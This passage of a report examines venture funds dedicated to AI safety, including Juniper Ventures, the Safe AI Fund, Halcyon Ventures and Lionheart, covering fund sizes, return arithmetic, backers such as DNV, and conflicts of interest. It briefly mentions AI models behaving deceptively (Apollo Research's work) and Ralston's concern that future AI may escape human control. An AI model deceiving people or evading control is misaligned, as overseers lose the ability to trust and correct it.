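Much less is known about Fund I. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) index entry shows that it filed on 9 July 2024 as part of a Delaware company named Juniper Ventures Master LLC, but gives no amount. Private Equity International's *Juniper Ventures overview* lists two funds without their sizes. It dates one to October 2025, which matches Fund II, and says the other closed in January 2026. The latter could be Fund I, if it kept accepting money for a year and a half, or another vehicle.

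The portfolio gives only a rough idea of Fund I's size. Three of the twelve companies were Fund II's first investments. The other nine may have come from Fund I, though some could be later Fund II investments. NFX lists Fitz's usual investment as $500,000, within a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million. If all nine came from Fund I, it would have spent about $4.5 million at the usual amount, but the total could be anywhere from $0.9 million to $13.5 million.

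Juniper has also raised money for at least one individual company. *Juniper Co-Invest* (2026), a summary of another Form D, describes a partnership named "Axiom Series A" that raised $10.3 million from four investors in March 2026. Fitz and Bohm are the partnership's executive officers. The summary does not specify which company named Axiom received the money or whether that company sells AI assurance.

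| Vehicle | Date of filing | Target | Raised by that date | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund I | 9 July 2024 | Not in the SEC's index | Not in the SEC's index | Not in the SEC's index |
| Fund II | 19 November 2025 | $25 million | $5.3 million | 10 |
| Axiom Series A | 26 March 2026 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million | 4 |

A vehicle like the one for Axiom lets investors back a company they already know about, instead of trusting the managers to choose ten or twenty. The four Axiom investors put in almost twice as much as the first ten investors in Fund II. This suggests that Juniper can raise money more easily for a particular deal than for its general strategy, though one deal is weak evidence.

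Juniper invests mostly at the pre-seed and seed stages, but it has also invested later. NeuronFeed, which tracks AI funding, lists the firm among the investors in Goodfire's Series B of February 2026, two rounds after seed.

A second SEC document, Form ADV, might settle the size of the funds. Investment advisers file it every year, and even venture capital advisers exempt from full registration must report the gross assets of each fund they manage. Altss, an investor database, lists the adviser number 332542 for "Juniper Ventures", but its profile puts the firm in Sunnyvale and describes Juniper Networks' products. The number may well belong to the AI safety firm, because a company that invests its own money usually doesn't need to file as an adviser. Without confirmation, though, figures filed under that number can't be reliably attributed to Fitz and Bohm's funds.

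Juniper has a legal reason to say little in public. It raised Fund II under Rule 506(b), which generally bars funds from advertising to investors. Most small venture funds use the same rule, and many do not disclose their size until they finish raising money.

### What a small fund can do

If Fund II reaches $25 million and charges the standard 2% a year for ten years, fees would take $5 million. The remaining $20 million could fund 40 investments of $500,000, with nothing reserved for later rounds. On the same terms, a $7.8 million fund could make about 12.

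A $500,000 investment through a SAFE with a valuation cap of $10 million buys 5% of a company, which later rounds might reduce to 3%. For that stake to return the whole $25 million fund, the company would have to sell for about $830 million. To triple the fund, it would have to sell for $2.5 billion. The same stake would return a $7.8 million fund if the company sold for $260 million, which is a much more common outcome for a successful security startup. A smaller fund therefore depends less on the enormous market that Juniper forecast, but it also has less money to support a company whose customers arrive late.

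### DNV's $2.5 million

DNV is the only investor in Juniper's main funds that has publicly disclosed the size of its commitment. DNV says its main business is managing risk, checking product quality and certifying companies' management systems, and that it works in more than 100 countries. Many of its customers are in shipping, oil and gas, and energy. Those industries are starting to put AI into equipment that can kill people when it fails, and DNV wants to be the company that checks it.

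DNV set up its investment arm, DNV Ventures, in 2020. It launched a "Trust in AI" fund in September 2024, after identifying 300 companies it might invest in (DNV, 2024). The fund's first investment was in the Danish company 2021.AI, whose software helps customers comply with the EU AI Act. Kaare Helle, the head of DNV Ventures, expected the Act to increase demand significantly. The EU has since postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, so that demand may take longer to appear than DNV expected.

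DNV and Juniper had worked together for six months on AI safety and the governance of industrial AI before DNV committed its money. Financial profit is probably not DNV's main reason for investing, since even tripling $2.5 million would matter little to a company of its size. A certification business can gain in other ways:

- **Knowledge of the market.** Juniper hears from founders early, often before they have a product. Limited partners normally receive regular reports on a fund's companies, so DNV can see which methods are working and perhaps invest directly later.
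- **Tools for its own services.** DNV planned to combine 2021.AI's software with its own expertise and sell the result as a complete compliance service. Frank Børre Pedersen, its digital assurance director, told Silicon Canals that the partnership could "enhance DNV's presence in AI assurance and certification".
- **Influence over how testing develops.** Europe's technical standards for AI are mostly unfinished. If many companies adopt a startup's method of testing, certifiers may end up using it too, and DNV would rather know about it early.

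DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* describes the company's capital, research and partnerships as ways to help shape the industry. It also asserts, without giving a source, that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because companies cannot trust them to scale safely. The figure needs better support because DNV sells assurance meant to provide that trust.

DNV's investments could create a conflict of interest. Customers pay a certifier for independent judgement, and DNV might one day assess a product made by a startup it partly owns, or accept test results from that startup's tools. The potential conflict through Juniper is tiny. DNV's commitment is 10% of Fund II's target, so if the fund reached its target and owned 5% of a startup, DNV's indirect share would be 0.5%. DNV would also have no say in choosing the startup. The potential conflict is greater with direct investments, such as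 DNV's stake in SplxAI, a company that sells automated red teaming for chatbots and had more than 20 large customers when DNV invested.

The arrangement gives Juniper money and a partner that already works with shipping lines and power companies. Young testing companies struggle to persuade such customers to try their products. Bohm said the partnership would "help our founders scale AI assurance solutions".

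The two firms worry about somewhat different things. DNV's 2026 position paper treats AI as one part of a larger system, such as a robotaxi, and looks for hidden risks, unclear responsibilities and unexpected interactions between machines and people. Juniper's partners talk about making AI beneficial for humanity. Fund II's first three investments fit both views to varying degrees:

| Company | DNV's description, in brief | Closest layer in Juniper's thesis |
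|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Detects and reduces deceptive behaviour in models | Model |
| Alien Labs | Verifies the identity of people and AI agents | Distribution |
| Workshop Labs | Builds private AI environments for sensitive data | Cloud |

An industrial customer could use identity checks or private AI now, while Apollo's work on deception matters mainly to the few companies that make advanced models.

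### The search for founders

Founders can pitch to Juniper through its website or by email. Juniper also looks for people who have not yet decided to start a company. Its main public effort to find them is a mentoring stream in MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors.

Fellows in the stream normally meet individually with a mentor for one or two hours a week, preferably in Berkeley. They can propose a project or develop one from Juniper's shortlist of unsolved problems in assurance. The firm is looking for machine learning researchers who want to put their work into practice, and for engineers or security specialists who have helped start a company. It values judgement and independence more than experience, and expects some of the best fellows to found or join assurance companies.

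This gives Juniper a way to find investments that takes only the partners' time. An investor learns much more about a possible founder from a few months of weekly meetings than from a pitch. The fellow gets advice from people who have built and sold companies, which few academic supervisors can offer. The MATS page does not say whether Juniper has any right to invest in what a fellow builds.

The shortlist may affect which research gets done. An investor will favour problems whose solutions somebody would buy, such as checking what an AI agent did in a company's computer systems. A fellow who wanted to study a danger that no customer worries about yet could still propose it, but might find a mentor from a university or nonprofit more useful.

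The language on Juniper's recruiting page is mostly about safety. Juniper seeks founders who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety" and invites them to build "the technologies necessary to make AI beneficial for humanity". Fitz's NFX profile has almost the same wording. The examples on the page are commercial. Juniper invites fellows to join "the likes of Goodfire, AIUC, and others", and both named companies are in its portfolio. The page has no guidance on what a founder should do if the safer product is harder to sell.

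## The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund

Geoff Ralston launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) on 17 April 2025 with one standard offer. Each startup gets $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million valuation cap, weekly meetings with Ralston, and help raising its seed round. Juniper's investments are usually larger and vary much more in size.

Ralston helped build Yahoo! Mail, became Yahoo's chief product officer, and later ran Lala Media, which Apple bought in 2009, according to MATS's *Geoff Ralston*. He also founded Imagine K12, an accelerator for education companies that later merged with Y Combinator. He joined Y Combinator as a partner in 2011 and was its president from 2019 to 2022. As an angel investor, he has backed more than 100 companies.

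When Geoff Ralston left Y Combinator, people invited him to give talks about startups, but he "would always just talk about AI", he told TIME. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026) reports that he thinks future AI systems may escape human control and that the leading AI companies are mostly being "incredibly irresponsible". He chose to respond with a venture fund because that was what he knew after 12 years at Y Combinator.

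The team is small. Private Equity International lists two partners, Michael and Nick Ralston, and an office in Mountain View, California. In *VCRM*, Nick Ralston describes how the fund replaced its spreadsheets and documents with software built using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He has published a version that other funds can use. The software handles pitches, portfolio tracking and partners' votes on investments, so Geoff Ralston may not make every decision alone.

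### What a startup gets

A $100,000 cheque would not pay an experienced engineer in San Francisco for a year, so the advice must be a large part of SAIF's appeal.

Ralston promised to be "hands-on with each startup". In the weekly meetings, which he calls office hours, he helps founders decide what to work on first and how to make something customers want. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, founders also get introductions to venture capital firms, institutional investors and potential partner companies. Most of the startups are American, but founders elsewhere can apply.

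SAIF also coaches founders on applying to Y Combinator. In *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, McKay compares the fund to a stepping stone to an accelerator. A founder could use SAIF's $100,000 to build a first version of a product, get into Y Combinator with it, and then raise a seed round from larger investors.

SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies by August 2026, and meeting each one for an hour a week would take up most of Ralston's working time. He probably meets companies less often once they have raised a seed round, or shares the meetings with his partners.

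Superscout describes SAIF as typically leading rounds, which seems unlikely. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and supplies much of the money, and $100,000 is too little for that in most seed rounds. The directory also lists SAIF as open to reinvesting in its companies but does not report how often the fund has done so.

### What the cheque could earn

According to Superscout's *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, the $10 million cap is "post-money", which means it includes the money a company raises through SAFEs. If the next round values the company at or above the cap, SAIF gets 1% of the company ($100,000 ÷ $10 million), before dilution by the new investors.

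If the company also signs SAFEs with other investors, SAIF's stake depends on the type of cap. With a post-money cap, those SAFEs reduce the founders' share and SAIF keeps its 1%. With the older pre-money cap, they would also reduce SAIF's share, to about 0.9% if the company raised another $1 million on the same terms.

If new investors valued the company below the cap, SAIF's stake would be larger, for example about 2% at a valuation of $5 million.

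If a company reached a valuation of $1 billion after three funding rounds in which new investors took 20% each time, SAIF's 1% stake would shrink to about 0.5%. That stake would be worth about $5 million, or 50 times the original $100,000 cheque. The return would cover that investment and 49 others of the same size that lost everything.

The same stake of 0.5% gives these results at other valuations:

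| Value of the company | Value of SAIF's stake | Multiple of the cheque | Other total losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | 5 | 4 |
| $600 million | $3 million | 30 | 29 |
| $1 billion | $5 million | 50 | 49 |
| $1.8 billion | $9 million | 90 | 89 |

Thirty cheques of $100,000 come to $3 million. If 29 of the companies failed, the last would have to be worth $600 million for SAIF to get its money back, and $1.8 billion to triple it. A single $1 billion company would return 1.7 times the money, or about 5% a year over ten years, before the fund's costs.

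SAIF therefore needs either one enormous success or several large ones. If every company either reached $1 billion or failed completely, one in 50 would have to succeed for the fund to break even on average. Even at that rate, a fund with 30 companies would have a 55% chance of having no successes. Some companies will end up between these two outcomes, and a few sales at $100 million would help a good deal.

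The $5 million is also only on paper until somebody buys the shares. A startup can reach a $1 billion valuation in a funding round and sell for much less a few years later, and investors from the later rounds often have the right to get their money back first.

### Size and backers

At the launch, Ralston declined to disclose the fund's size, its backers or how many startups he planned to invest in, McKay reported. Superscout also lists the size as undisclosed, and it can't be inferred from the $10 million valuation cap.

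If SAIF made every investment on its standard terms, it had invested just under $3 million by August 2026. Further investments in the same companies would raise that total, and the fund may have much more in reserve.

Ralston is the only known backer. TIME reports that he "used his money" to launch the fund, which could mean he supplied all of its capital or only enough to get started. He told the magazine that he had been more willing to "sacrifice dollars" for a better future than to become a public figure. This suggests that a substantial part of the money is his but does not rule out other investors.

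A general partner who charged the usual 2% a year on $3 million would have $60,000 to run the fund, which would not pay one full salary in Mountain View, let alone three. Either SAIF manages a good deal more than it has visibly invested, or Ralston is covering some of the costs himself.

If he is the main investor, he has more freedom than Juniper's partners. He does not have to convince limited partners that the market for AI assurance will be huge, and he can wait longer for companies to succeed. He can also change what the fund invests in without asking many people. But fewer outsiders can object if he chooses badly or strays from the fund's purpose.

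### How broad the purpose is

Ralston wrote in his launch post that if a company "is related to AI safety and / or security, we're interested". He called this "a broad space" and gave six examples of what he wanted to fund. All six could reduce a risk from AI, but most would also be useful in a world without advanced AI:

| What Ralston asked for | How it could reduce risks from AI | Other uses |
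|---|---|---|
| Much better information security | Protects AI models from theft | Protects any business from hackers |
| Help for consumers in spotting disinformation | Exposes fakes made with AI | Exposes propaganda written by people |
| Alignment and interpretability tools for advanced models | Help developers understand and correct a model's behaviour | Help developers find ordinary faults |
| Superhuman forecasting tools | Warn governments of dangerous developments | Help traders and companies plan |
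| Early warning of biothreats and new pathogens | Detects a disease that someone designed with AI | Detects natural outbreaks |
| Better negotiation tools | Help countries agree on limits for AI | Help companies and countries make trade deals |

Only alignment and interpretability directly concern how AI models behave. The other areas mostly help society withstand or respond to AI's effects. This is a reasonable view of safety, since early warning of an epidemic is valuable whether the pathogen arose naturally or a terrorist made it with AI's help. But such a broad view makes it hard to tell what falls outside the fund's scope.

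Forecasting and negotiation are the most doubtful entries. A superhuman forecaster would be a very capable AI system, and a hedge fund might pay more for it than a foreign ministry would. Negotiation software could help two governments reach a treaty, or help one company gain an advantage over another. The effect of such products on AI safety depends on who buys them and why, and an early investor with 1% of the company has little influence over either.

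Other descriptions of the fund add to this list. McKay includes governance and compliance tools. Metacast's *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), the description of a podcast interview with Ralston, lists biosafety, interpretability and misinformation as key areas. Superscout adds educational products that foster "social and emotional resilience". A school programme of that kind might help children who rely too heavily on AI companions, but its purpose is very different from protecting a model from theft.

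According to Superscout, the fund's only stated exclusion is fully autonomous weapons, which probably means weapons that can choose and attack a target without a human decision. The fund could still invest in a company that makes drones that wait for a person's approval before firing, or military software that only recommends targets, if the company could also make a case for safety or security.

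The definition rules out most AI startups. A company that uses AI to write advertisements or do bookkeeping would not qualify unless it also dealt with some risk. It is much less clear whether the fund would reject a company that offered some protection but also made AI more powerful, such as one whose interpretability tools let developers build stronger models faster. Ralston asked at the launch whether people can "accelerate safely", so speeding up AI progress would not by itself lead SAIF to reject a company.

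Juniper's purpose is about as broad as SAIF's, but it includes energy and computing and does not list disease or diplomacy. For SAIF, the choice of founder may matter more than the field. Ralston wrote that the fund was open-minded about subject matter "but very selective on people and ideas".

TIME reports that Ralston's team has since become "a little less optimistic" about whether it was making a difference, and that SAIF began to concentrate more on catastrophic risks. TIME does not say when this happened or whether the fund stopped considering any of its original fields. In 2026 Ralston also launched a nonprofit to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion from philanthropists to defend against pathogens and pandemics. Biothreat warning was one of the six fields in which he had hoped to find startups, but for this plan he is seeking donations worth several hundred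 times the total of SAIF's first cheques.

### The companies

In an opinion article in late 2025, Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, named three of SAIF's investments as examples of startups that could make money from safety:

- Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI models are running.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops insurance standards for AI agents.
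- Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses from digital attacks.

He also mentioned investments in biothreats, identity assurance, fact verification and the security of data centres, without naming the companies.

Juniper has also invested in Lucid Computing and AIUC. The overlap is unsurprising because few startups work on AI assurance, but the two funds' results will partly depend on the same companies. It also makes it harder to tell how much difference either fund's money made.

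The fund's portfolio has grown steadily. Superscout gives a total of more than 25 companies, and TIME gave nearly 30 in August 2026, the most recent dated figure. That is a little under two new investments a month since the launch. Superscout dates the fund's founding to 2024 and TIME to 2025. Both could be right if Ralston set up the fund, or made some investments, before he announced it.

Public sources name about a third of the companies. Superscout lists eight: AgentHub, Archia, Astha AI, Chimera Cybersecurity, Goodfire, Mission Control AI, NewsGuard and SureMark. Ralston named only one of these, Chimera, in his article. Fundable, a data platform for startup investors, lists only one investment, in Glacis. Lucid Computing and AIUC bring the total to 11, eight of which Ralston has not confirmed.

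Goodfire and NewsGuard are odd choices for a fund that invests before the seed round. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, was founded in 2018, and Goodfire had raised its seed round by 2024. Neither would have had much reason to accept $100,000 at a $10 million cap in April 2025. SAIF may have invested on other terms, or Superscout may have confused the fund's investments with Ralston's personal ones.

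If Superscout's list is otherwise right, the portfolio is more conventional than the launch post suggested. Four of the eight companies test, secure or manage AI agents, a field that Ralston did not single out in 2025 but that many businesses now worry about. None of the 11 named companies is known for forecasting or negotiation tools, which are among the broadest parts of SAIF's purpose, though the unnamed majority of the portfolio could include some that are.

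## Halcyon Ventures and other funds with a safety purpose

Mike McCormick ran Halcyon as a nonprofit for about two years before adding a venture fund. The nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, makes grants, helps people start organisations and advises experienced leaders who want to move into AI safety. The fund, Halcyon Ventures, invests in companies. McCormick runs both, so he can offer a founder either a grant or an investment.

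### From venture capital to a nonprofit and back

From 2017 to 2022, McCormick was a partner at GreatPoint Ventures, which manages more than $1 billion. He told the Delphi Podcast in October 2025 that he left partly because a venture investment is a "really narrow tool" for a global problem, and he also wanted to fund research, policy work and public communication. He disliked investment committees too, saying that about 80% of the work of closing a deal was persuading his own colleagues and the other 20% was persuading the company's chief executive.

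The nonprofit probably dates from 2023, although the online profile *Mike Mccormick* gives 2022. In Founder Lodge's podcast *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick said in 2025 that Halcyon had started two years earlier. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, which summarises the nonprofit's US tax returns, has nothing before 2023, and Halcyon spent only $141,458 that year, which is consistent with an organisation that had just opened. The 2022 date is probably when McCormick began making grants on his own. His biography in MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* also dates his work on grants and investments in this field to that year.

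The fund followed in 2025. *HALCYON VENTURES*, an entry in FINTRX's directory of investment advisers, lists it as a limited liability company in Santa Monica, California, with McCormick as managing member. The nonprofit also has a Santa Monica address, although McCormick's own profile places him in San Francisco.

"Security and resilience for the AGI era" covers three fields: AI safety and alignment, biosecurity, and cybersecurity. The project ideas on Halcyon's MATS page range from interpretability and AI consciousness to screening orders for synthetic DNA, better protective equipment, and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. McCormick includes protective equipment such as masks, which would be useful in any pandemic whatever its origin, because AI could help somebody make a dangerous virus.

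At a retreat for about 20 leaders in AI and AI security, Halcyon drew a grid on the floor and had the guests stand where they thought the world should be. One axis ran from slowing AI down to speeding it up, and the other from centralising control of it to spreading control widely. McCormick says his own position on the grid changes, so for the portfolio he looks for projects that would be worth having anywhere on it.

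This is a sensible rule for someone who is unsure about AI policy, but it doesn't exclude products that also speed AI up. Halcyon has invested in an unnamed company that is building enormous computing clusters with military-grade security. These clusters would make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model, but they would also give AI developers more computing power, which people who want to slow AI down might not welcome.

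### How an idea gets a grant or an investment

Halcyon usually begins with a person and not a business plan. The best-documented example is Eric Ho, who was running a company called RippleMatch when he became worried about advanced AI. McCormick described what happened next:

1. Halcyon offered Ho and his head of AI grants to leave their jobs and work out what to do.
2. It invited them to a retreat, where they met AI researchers and other founders.
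3. They settled on interpretability and started Goodfire.
4. Halcyon invested in Goodfire's seed round.
5. Anthropic, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and others invested in a larger Series A.

Nobody had to know at the first step whether the result would be a company. McCormick said he was "sort of agnostic" about that and cared more about whether the person did something ambitious. Halcyon Futures can make a founding grant if the founder chooses to start a nonprofit, and Halcyon Ventures wants to be the first investor if the founder starts a company.

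Some ideas clearly suit either grants or investment. Policy work needs grants because advising a parliament is unlikely to make a profit, while a firewall for AI agents has obvious customers. Interpretability could be funded either way. Goodfire sells it commercially, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds open-source tools for understanding AI systems. McCormick has invested in Goodfire and has been on Transluce's board since 2024. Transluce can publish a method that helps everyone, including Goodfire's competitors, but Goodfire's investors need the company to keep some advantage that customers will pay for.

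There is no fixed timetable for moving from a grant to an investment. McCormick called the process "totally bespoke". He has known some founders for more than a year before investing, whereas investors in a competitive round sometimes get only a few days. But by October 2025, only a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had come through the nonprofit's career programme. The rest were in companies already raising their first or second round.

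With those companies, McCormick has less time to learn what the founders want. He looks for founders with a particular advantage in their field. If a company promises military-grade security, for example, they might have long experience protecting government systems. He also looks for commitment to the mission, which is harder to judge because, as he admitted, good founders can be good at faking it. One sign he trusts is a personal sacrifice, such as giving up a prestigious career. Another is an interest in how the company will be governed, such as a willingness to form a public benefit corporation or to appoint independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences.

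Both signs are better evidence about founders at the start than about their companies later. A founder who gave up a high salary in 2024 may still face investors in 2028 who want faster growth. Independent directors could help then if they have enough votes.

### Conflicts of interest

McCormick told the podcast that the nonprofit was comparable to a venture firm's "platform team", the staff who find founders, customers and useful contacts. The nonprofit had spent two years getting to know AI laboratories, researchers, lawmakers and heads of corporate security, and he said the fund "really benefits from that".

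This is good for the fund's investors, who get a network that donors paid for. The donors get no share of any profit. Suppose a nonprofit gives ten people $50,000 each to explore ideas, and three of them start promising companies. Its donors have spent $500,000, including $350,000 on people who started nothing of interest to an investor. A sister fund can then invest in the three companies without having paid for the other seven searches. An ordinary venture fund would have to cover that cost from its fees or do without the search.

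Donors might not mind if they gave the money to get more people working on AI safety, since three new companies would serve that goal whoever owns the shares. It would become a problem if the nonprofit began to choose people for their value to the fund, because it could then reject good grant candidates who want to study dangers with no paying customers.

The nonprofit paid McCormick $283,181 in 2024, while a general partner's share of the fund's profit could be worth many times that if one company did extremely well. He has not disclosed what share he takes or whether any of it goes to the nonprofit. If he takes the usual 20%, he has a personal reason to prefer that a promising idea become a company, even when a nonprofit would do more good with it.

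A founder is also in a weak position to refuse an offer from Halcyon Ventures. Someone who used a Halcyon grant to leave a job and met a co-founder at its retreat may find it awkward to tell the fund that another investor has offered a better price. The fund may know more about the founder than any rival investor does.

The nonprofit files its tax returns on Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations. US law generally forbids private foundations from using their assets to benefit the people who run them, although incidental benefits are allowed. A grant to someone who might later start a company is easy to justify, but it would be much harder to justify one that supported a company in which the fund already owned shares.

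It is unclear whether the nonprofit, an earlier investment vehicle or McCormick himself bought the original stake in Goodfire. McCormick says "we" invested in Goodfire's seed round, but the company had raised that round by 2024, a year before the date usually given for Halcyon Ventures' launch. His profile includes Goodfire in a single list that combines the fund's holdings with "previous investments". If the nonprofit bought the stake, any profit would pay for more grants. If it was a private investment, the profit would go to private investors, even though a charitable grant had helped the founders get started.

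Few people are in a position to object to a decision. McCormick is the fund's only general partner, and he compared himself to a "benevolent dictator". Max Henderson and Kellie Liket, the nonprofit's two other officers and directors outside the paid staff, each spent about an hour a week on it in 2024. A newer employee, Ross Matican, has the title "Investor & Grantmaker", so investing and grantmaking overlap below McCormick as well. Fifth Era's *Meet Our AI Partners* lists a second partner, Nick Rausenbusch, but does not explain what authority he has over investments.

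McCormick does consult an advisory board. He said its members lead alignment research at Anthropic, run cybersecurity at Google DeepMind or helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute. The board also includes a former president of Y Combinator, who could be either Geoff Ralston of SAIF or Sam Altman of OpenAI. These people can judge technical claims far better than most investors. Some also work for companies that might buy from Halcyon's startups or invest in them, as Anthropic did in Goodfire.

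Simple rules would reduce most of these conflicts. The nonprofit could have directors with no stake in the fund decide on any grant connected to one of the fund's companies, and the fund could give the nonprofit a fixed share of its profit. Another nonprofit called Halcyon, which works on climate, health and fairness in technology, has no connection with McCormick. It closed a $5 million pilot fund in 2022 to invest in graduates of its own fellowships, and kept that fund within its own organization.

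### Size and backers

The nonprofit's finances are fairly easy to follow because its tax returns are public:

| Halcyon Futures | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Expenses | $0.14 million | $1.7 million |
| Assets at the end of the year | $3.4 million | $3.3 million |

Grantable lists three grants for 2024, to Center for New Data ($100,000), Clarity AI Research ($65,000) and Manifold for Charity ($20,000). They total $185,000, or about 11% of the year's expenses. The salaries of McCormick and the head of operations came to about $437,000. The small share spent on grants fits McCormick's statement that people come to Halcyon mainly for the network and that most of those it helps get no grant. Grantable's list does not include the career grants to Goodfire's founders, which Halcyon may have recorded as another kind of expense or someone else may have paid.

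The fund discloses much less. FINTRX does not give its size, and McCormick did not mention it in the interview. He said he raises money "just like any other VC fund" from limited partners who hope for a return, and that all of them were "super mission aligned". Granted AI, a directory of grants, puts the portfolio at 13 or more companies, but one of its five examples is Transluce, so the count probably mixes grants with investments.

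One backer has identified itself. Fifth Era invests in other venture funds instead of directly in startups, and lists Halcyon among its first eight commitments to AI specialists, without amounts or dates. Its selection of Halcyon's companies is:

- Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company
- Confident Security
- Goodfire
- Gray Swan
- Lucid Computing
- Softmax

Juniper has invested in all of these except Confident Security. Fifth Era also gives Halcyon's headquarters as London, which is probably a mistake.

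Fifth Era does not appear to put the mission first. It offers its own investors "exposure to hundreds of early-stage AI companies", and most of the other seven funds invest in all kinds of AI. Fifth Era presents safety as a promising part of the AI economy. This may help McCormick, who could raise a larger fund if ordinary investors think safety is profitable, but such investors are also more likely to object if he chooses a safer company over a more profitable one. He may have described his limited partners before Fifth Era became one.

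Directories also mix up the two Halcyons. The startup Asymmetric Security raised $4.2 million in January 2026. Founder Lodge lists the nonprofit as an investor in the round, while Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists the fund, along with Ralston, Matt Clifford and others. The fund is the more likely investor. Halcyon's share of the round is unknown.

### The $300 million in later funding

Halcyon measures its success by the number of organisations it has helped to start and the money they have raised since. McCormick's figures have grown quickly:

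| Source | Organisations | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi Podcast, October 2025 | 16 | About $250 million |
| Founder Lodge, undated | More than 20 | More than $300 million |
| Granted AI, undated | 20 | More than $350 million |

The first two totals are McCormick's own claims, and the third appears to repeat a later version of them. All three describe the results of about two years' work, though they must come from different dates. None comes with a list of the organisations counted and how much each raised.

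The average for the middle row is about $15 million per organisation, but this probably doesn't represent a typical organisation. Venture rounds vary so much in size that two or three companies could account for most of the $300 million, while a nonprofit with a $1 million budget would barely change the total.

Halcyon's contribution is also hard to determine. The nonprofit spent less than $1.9 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, so the claimed $300 million is more than 160 times its spending. An introduction to the right investor can be worth a great deal, and Ho might have stayed at RippleMatch without Halcyon's help. But McCormick deliberately recruits people who have already built companies, who can often raise money without him. Juniper and SAIF could also count some of the same companies in their own totals.

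Even if Halcyon deserved credit for every dollar, the total would not measure safety, because investors pay for the profit they expect. McCormick said he almost never uses the words "AI safety" with mainstream venture capitalists, because many associate them with tinfoil hats. They become interested when he talks instead about tools that make models "more performant", easier to steer and safer. This is a good way to raise money for useful work, but it means a large round may reflect demand for better-performing models as much as for safer ones.

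The total could rise even as AI systems became more dangerous, because frightened customers would buy more security products and investors would put more money into the companies that sell them. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer used a company's tool to find a serious fault, then fixed it or decided not to release the model.

### Broader funds and newer candidates

Several other investors have a purpose close to Halcyon's but fail the tests for a dedicated fund:

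| Fund | Purpose in its own or its founder's words | Why it does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Lionheart Ventures | "The wise development of transformative technologies" | Opened in 2019 and also invests in mental health |
| Mythos Ventures | "Prosocial technologies for the transformative AI era" | A product can help society without reducing a risk from AI |
| Polaris Ventures | "A future guided by wisdom and compassion for all" | Not limited to AI |
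| Metaplanet | Innovation "for the benefit of humankind" | Not limited to AI |
| Babuschkin Ventures | "AI and agentic systems that advance humanity" | The startups do not have to reduce risks |

Lionheart is the oldest of these funds with a clear founding date. Gilion's *Lionheart Ventures* gives the year as 2019 and reports 14 investments as of April 2025. The founder is David Langer, who studied mathematics at St Anne's College, Oxford, according to the college's page, also titled *Lionheart Ventures*. The fund is not limited to the risks of AI, since its other main field is "frontier mental health technologies". Its holdings include the meditation app Calm and Lucid Computing, which Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon have also backed.

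Mythos comes closest to meeting the purpose test. Like Halcyon, it defines its investments by the arrival of very powerful AI. But Halcyon's phrase "security and resilience" implies protection from some danger, while the "prosocial" technology Mythos looks for could be a good AI tutor. The two firms may still like many of the same startups, and McCormick spoke warmly of the man who runs Mythos.

Polaris and Metaplanet are broader still. Either could support AI safety for years without changing its stated purpose, and either could also stop.

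Babuschkin Ventures is the most interesting newer candidate, but it does not qualify. Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, left Elon Musk's company xAI in August 2025 to start it. In the announcement that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, he promised to support safety research, but the startups he wanted were ones whose AI systems "advance humanity". A company making AI agents for chemists would fit that description whether or not it reduced any danger. Verdict described the firm as dedicated to AI safety research and safety startups, which would easily pass the purpose test, but Babuschkin's own words are better evidence than a summary of them. A portfolio made up mainly of safety companies would be a good reason to reconsider.

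Catalyze ran an incubation programme for AI safety founders in London in the winter of 2024–25, which accepted both companies and nonprofits. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* reported that members of Catalyze's Seed Funding Network gave some of the new organisations their first money. The network brings separate funders together and, unlike a venture fund, has no pool of capital of its own.

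### Lionheart's stake in Anthropic

Lionheart also owns, or has owned, shares in Anthropic. Fifth Era and Gilion both list Anthropic in Lionheart's portfolio, but neither gives the size of the stake or the price Lionheart paid. McCormick told the podcast in October 2025 that Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of about $170 billion. Lionheart's stake may therefore be the most profitable investment that any fund with a safety purpose has made.

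Even a small early stake in Anthropic could return most of the money in a $25 million fund. If a fund had invested $250,000 when Anthropic was worth $1 billion, and later rounds had halved its percentage, its shares would be worth about $21 million at a $170 billion valuation, or 85 times what it paid. Lionheart's actual gain could be much larger or smaller than in this example.

Whether this counts as a successful investment in AI safety depends on what one thinks of Anthropic. People worried about AI safety left OpenAI to found it in 2021. The founders formed a benefit corporation and gave control of the business to a charitable trust, whose independent trustees have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security (Hwang and Lund, 2025). That is a stronger version of the protection McCormick looks for in a startup. Anthropic also tries to find dangerous behaviour in its models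 before release, and it invested in Goodfire. If somebody is going to build the most advanced AI, it may be better for a company with these concerns to be among the leaders, where it can influence how others behave. On this view, an early investor helped a more careful company compete with less careful ones.

The opposing view is that Anthropic creates the danger that safety companies are supposed to reduce. It trains some of the most capable models, and most of the money it raises goes toward making them more capable. McCormick believes the leading laboratories are "locked in this race", and every strong competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. A trust with the power to replace directors still cannot make a powerful model harmless or slow down a rival. Someone who thinks the race is the main problem would see investing in Anthropic as contributing to it, however sincere the founders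 were.

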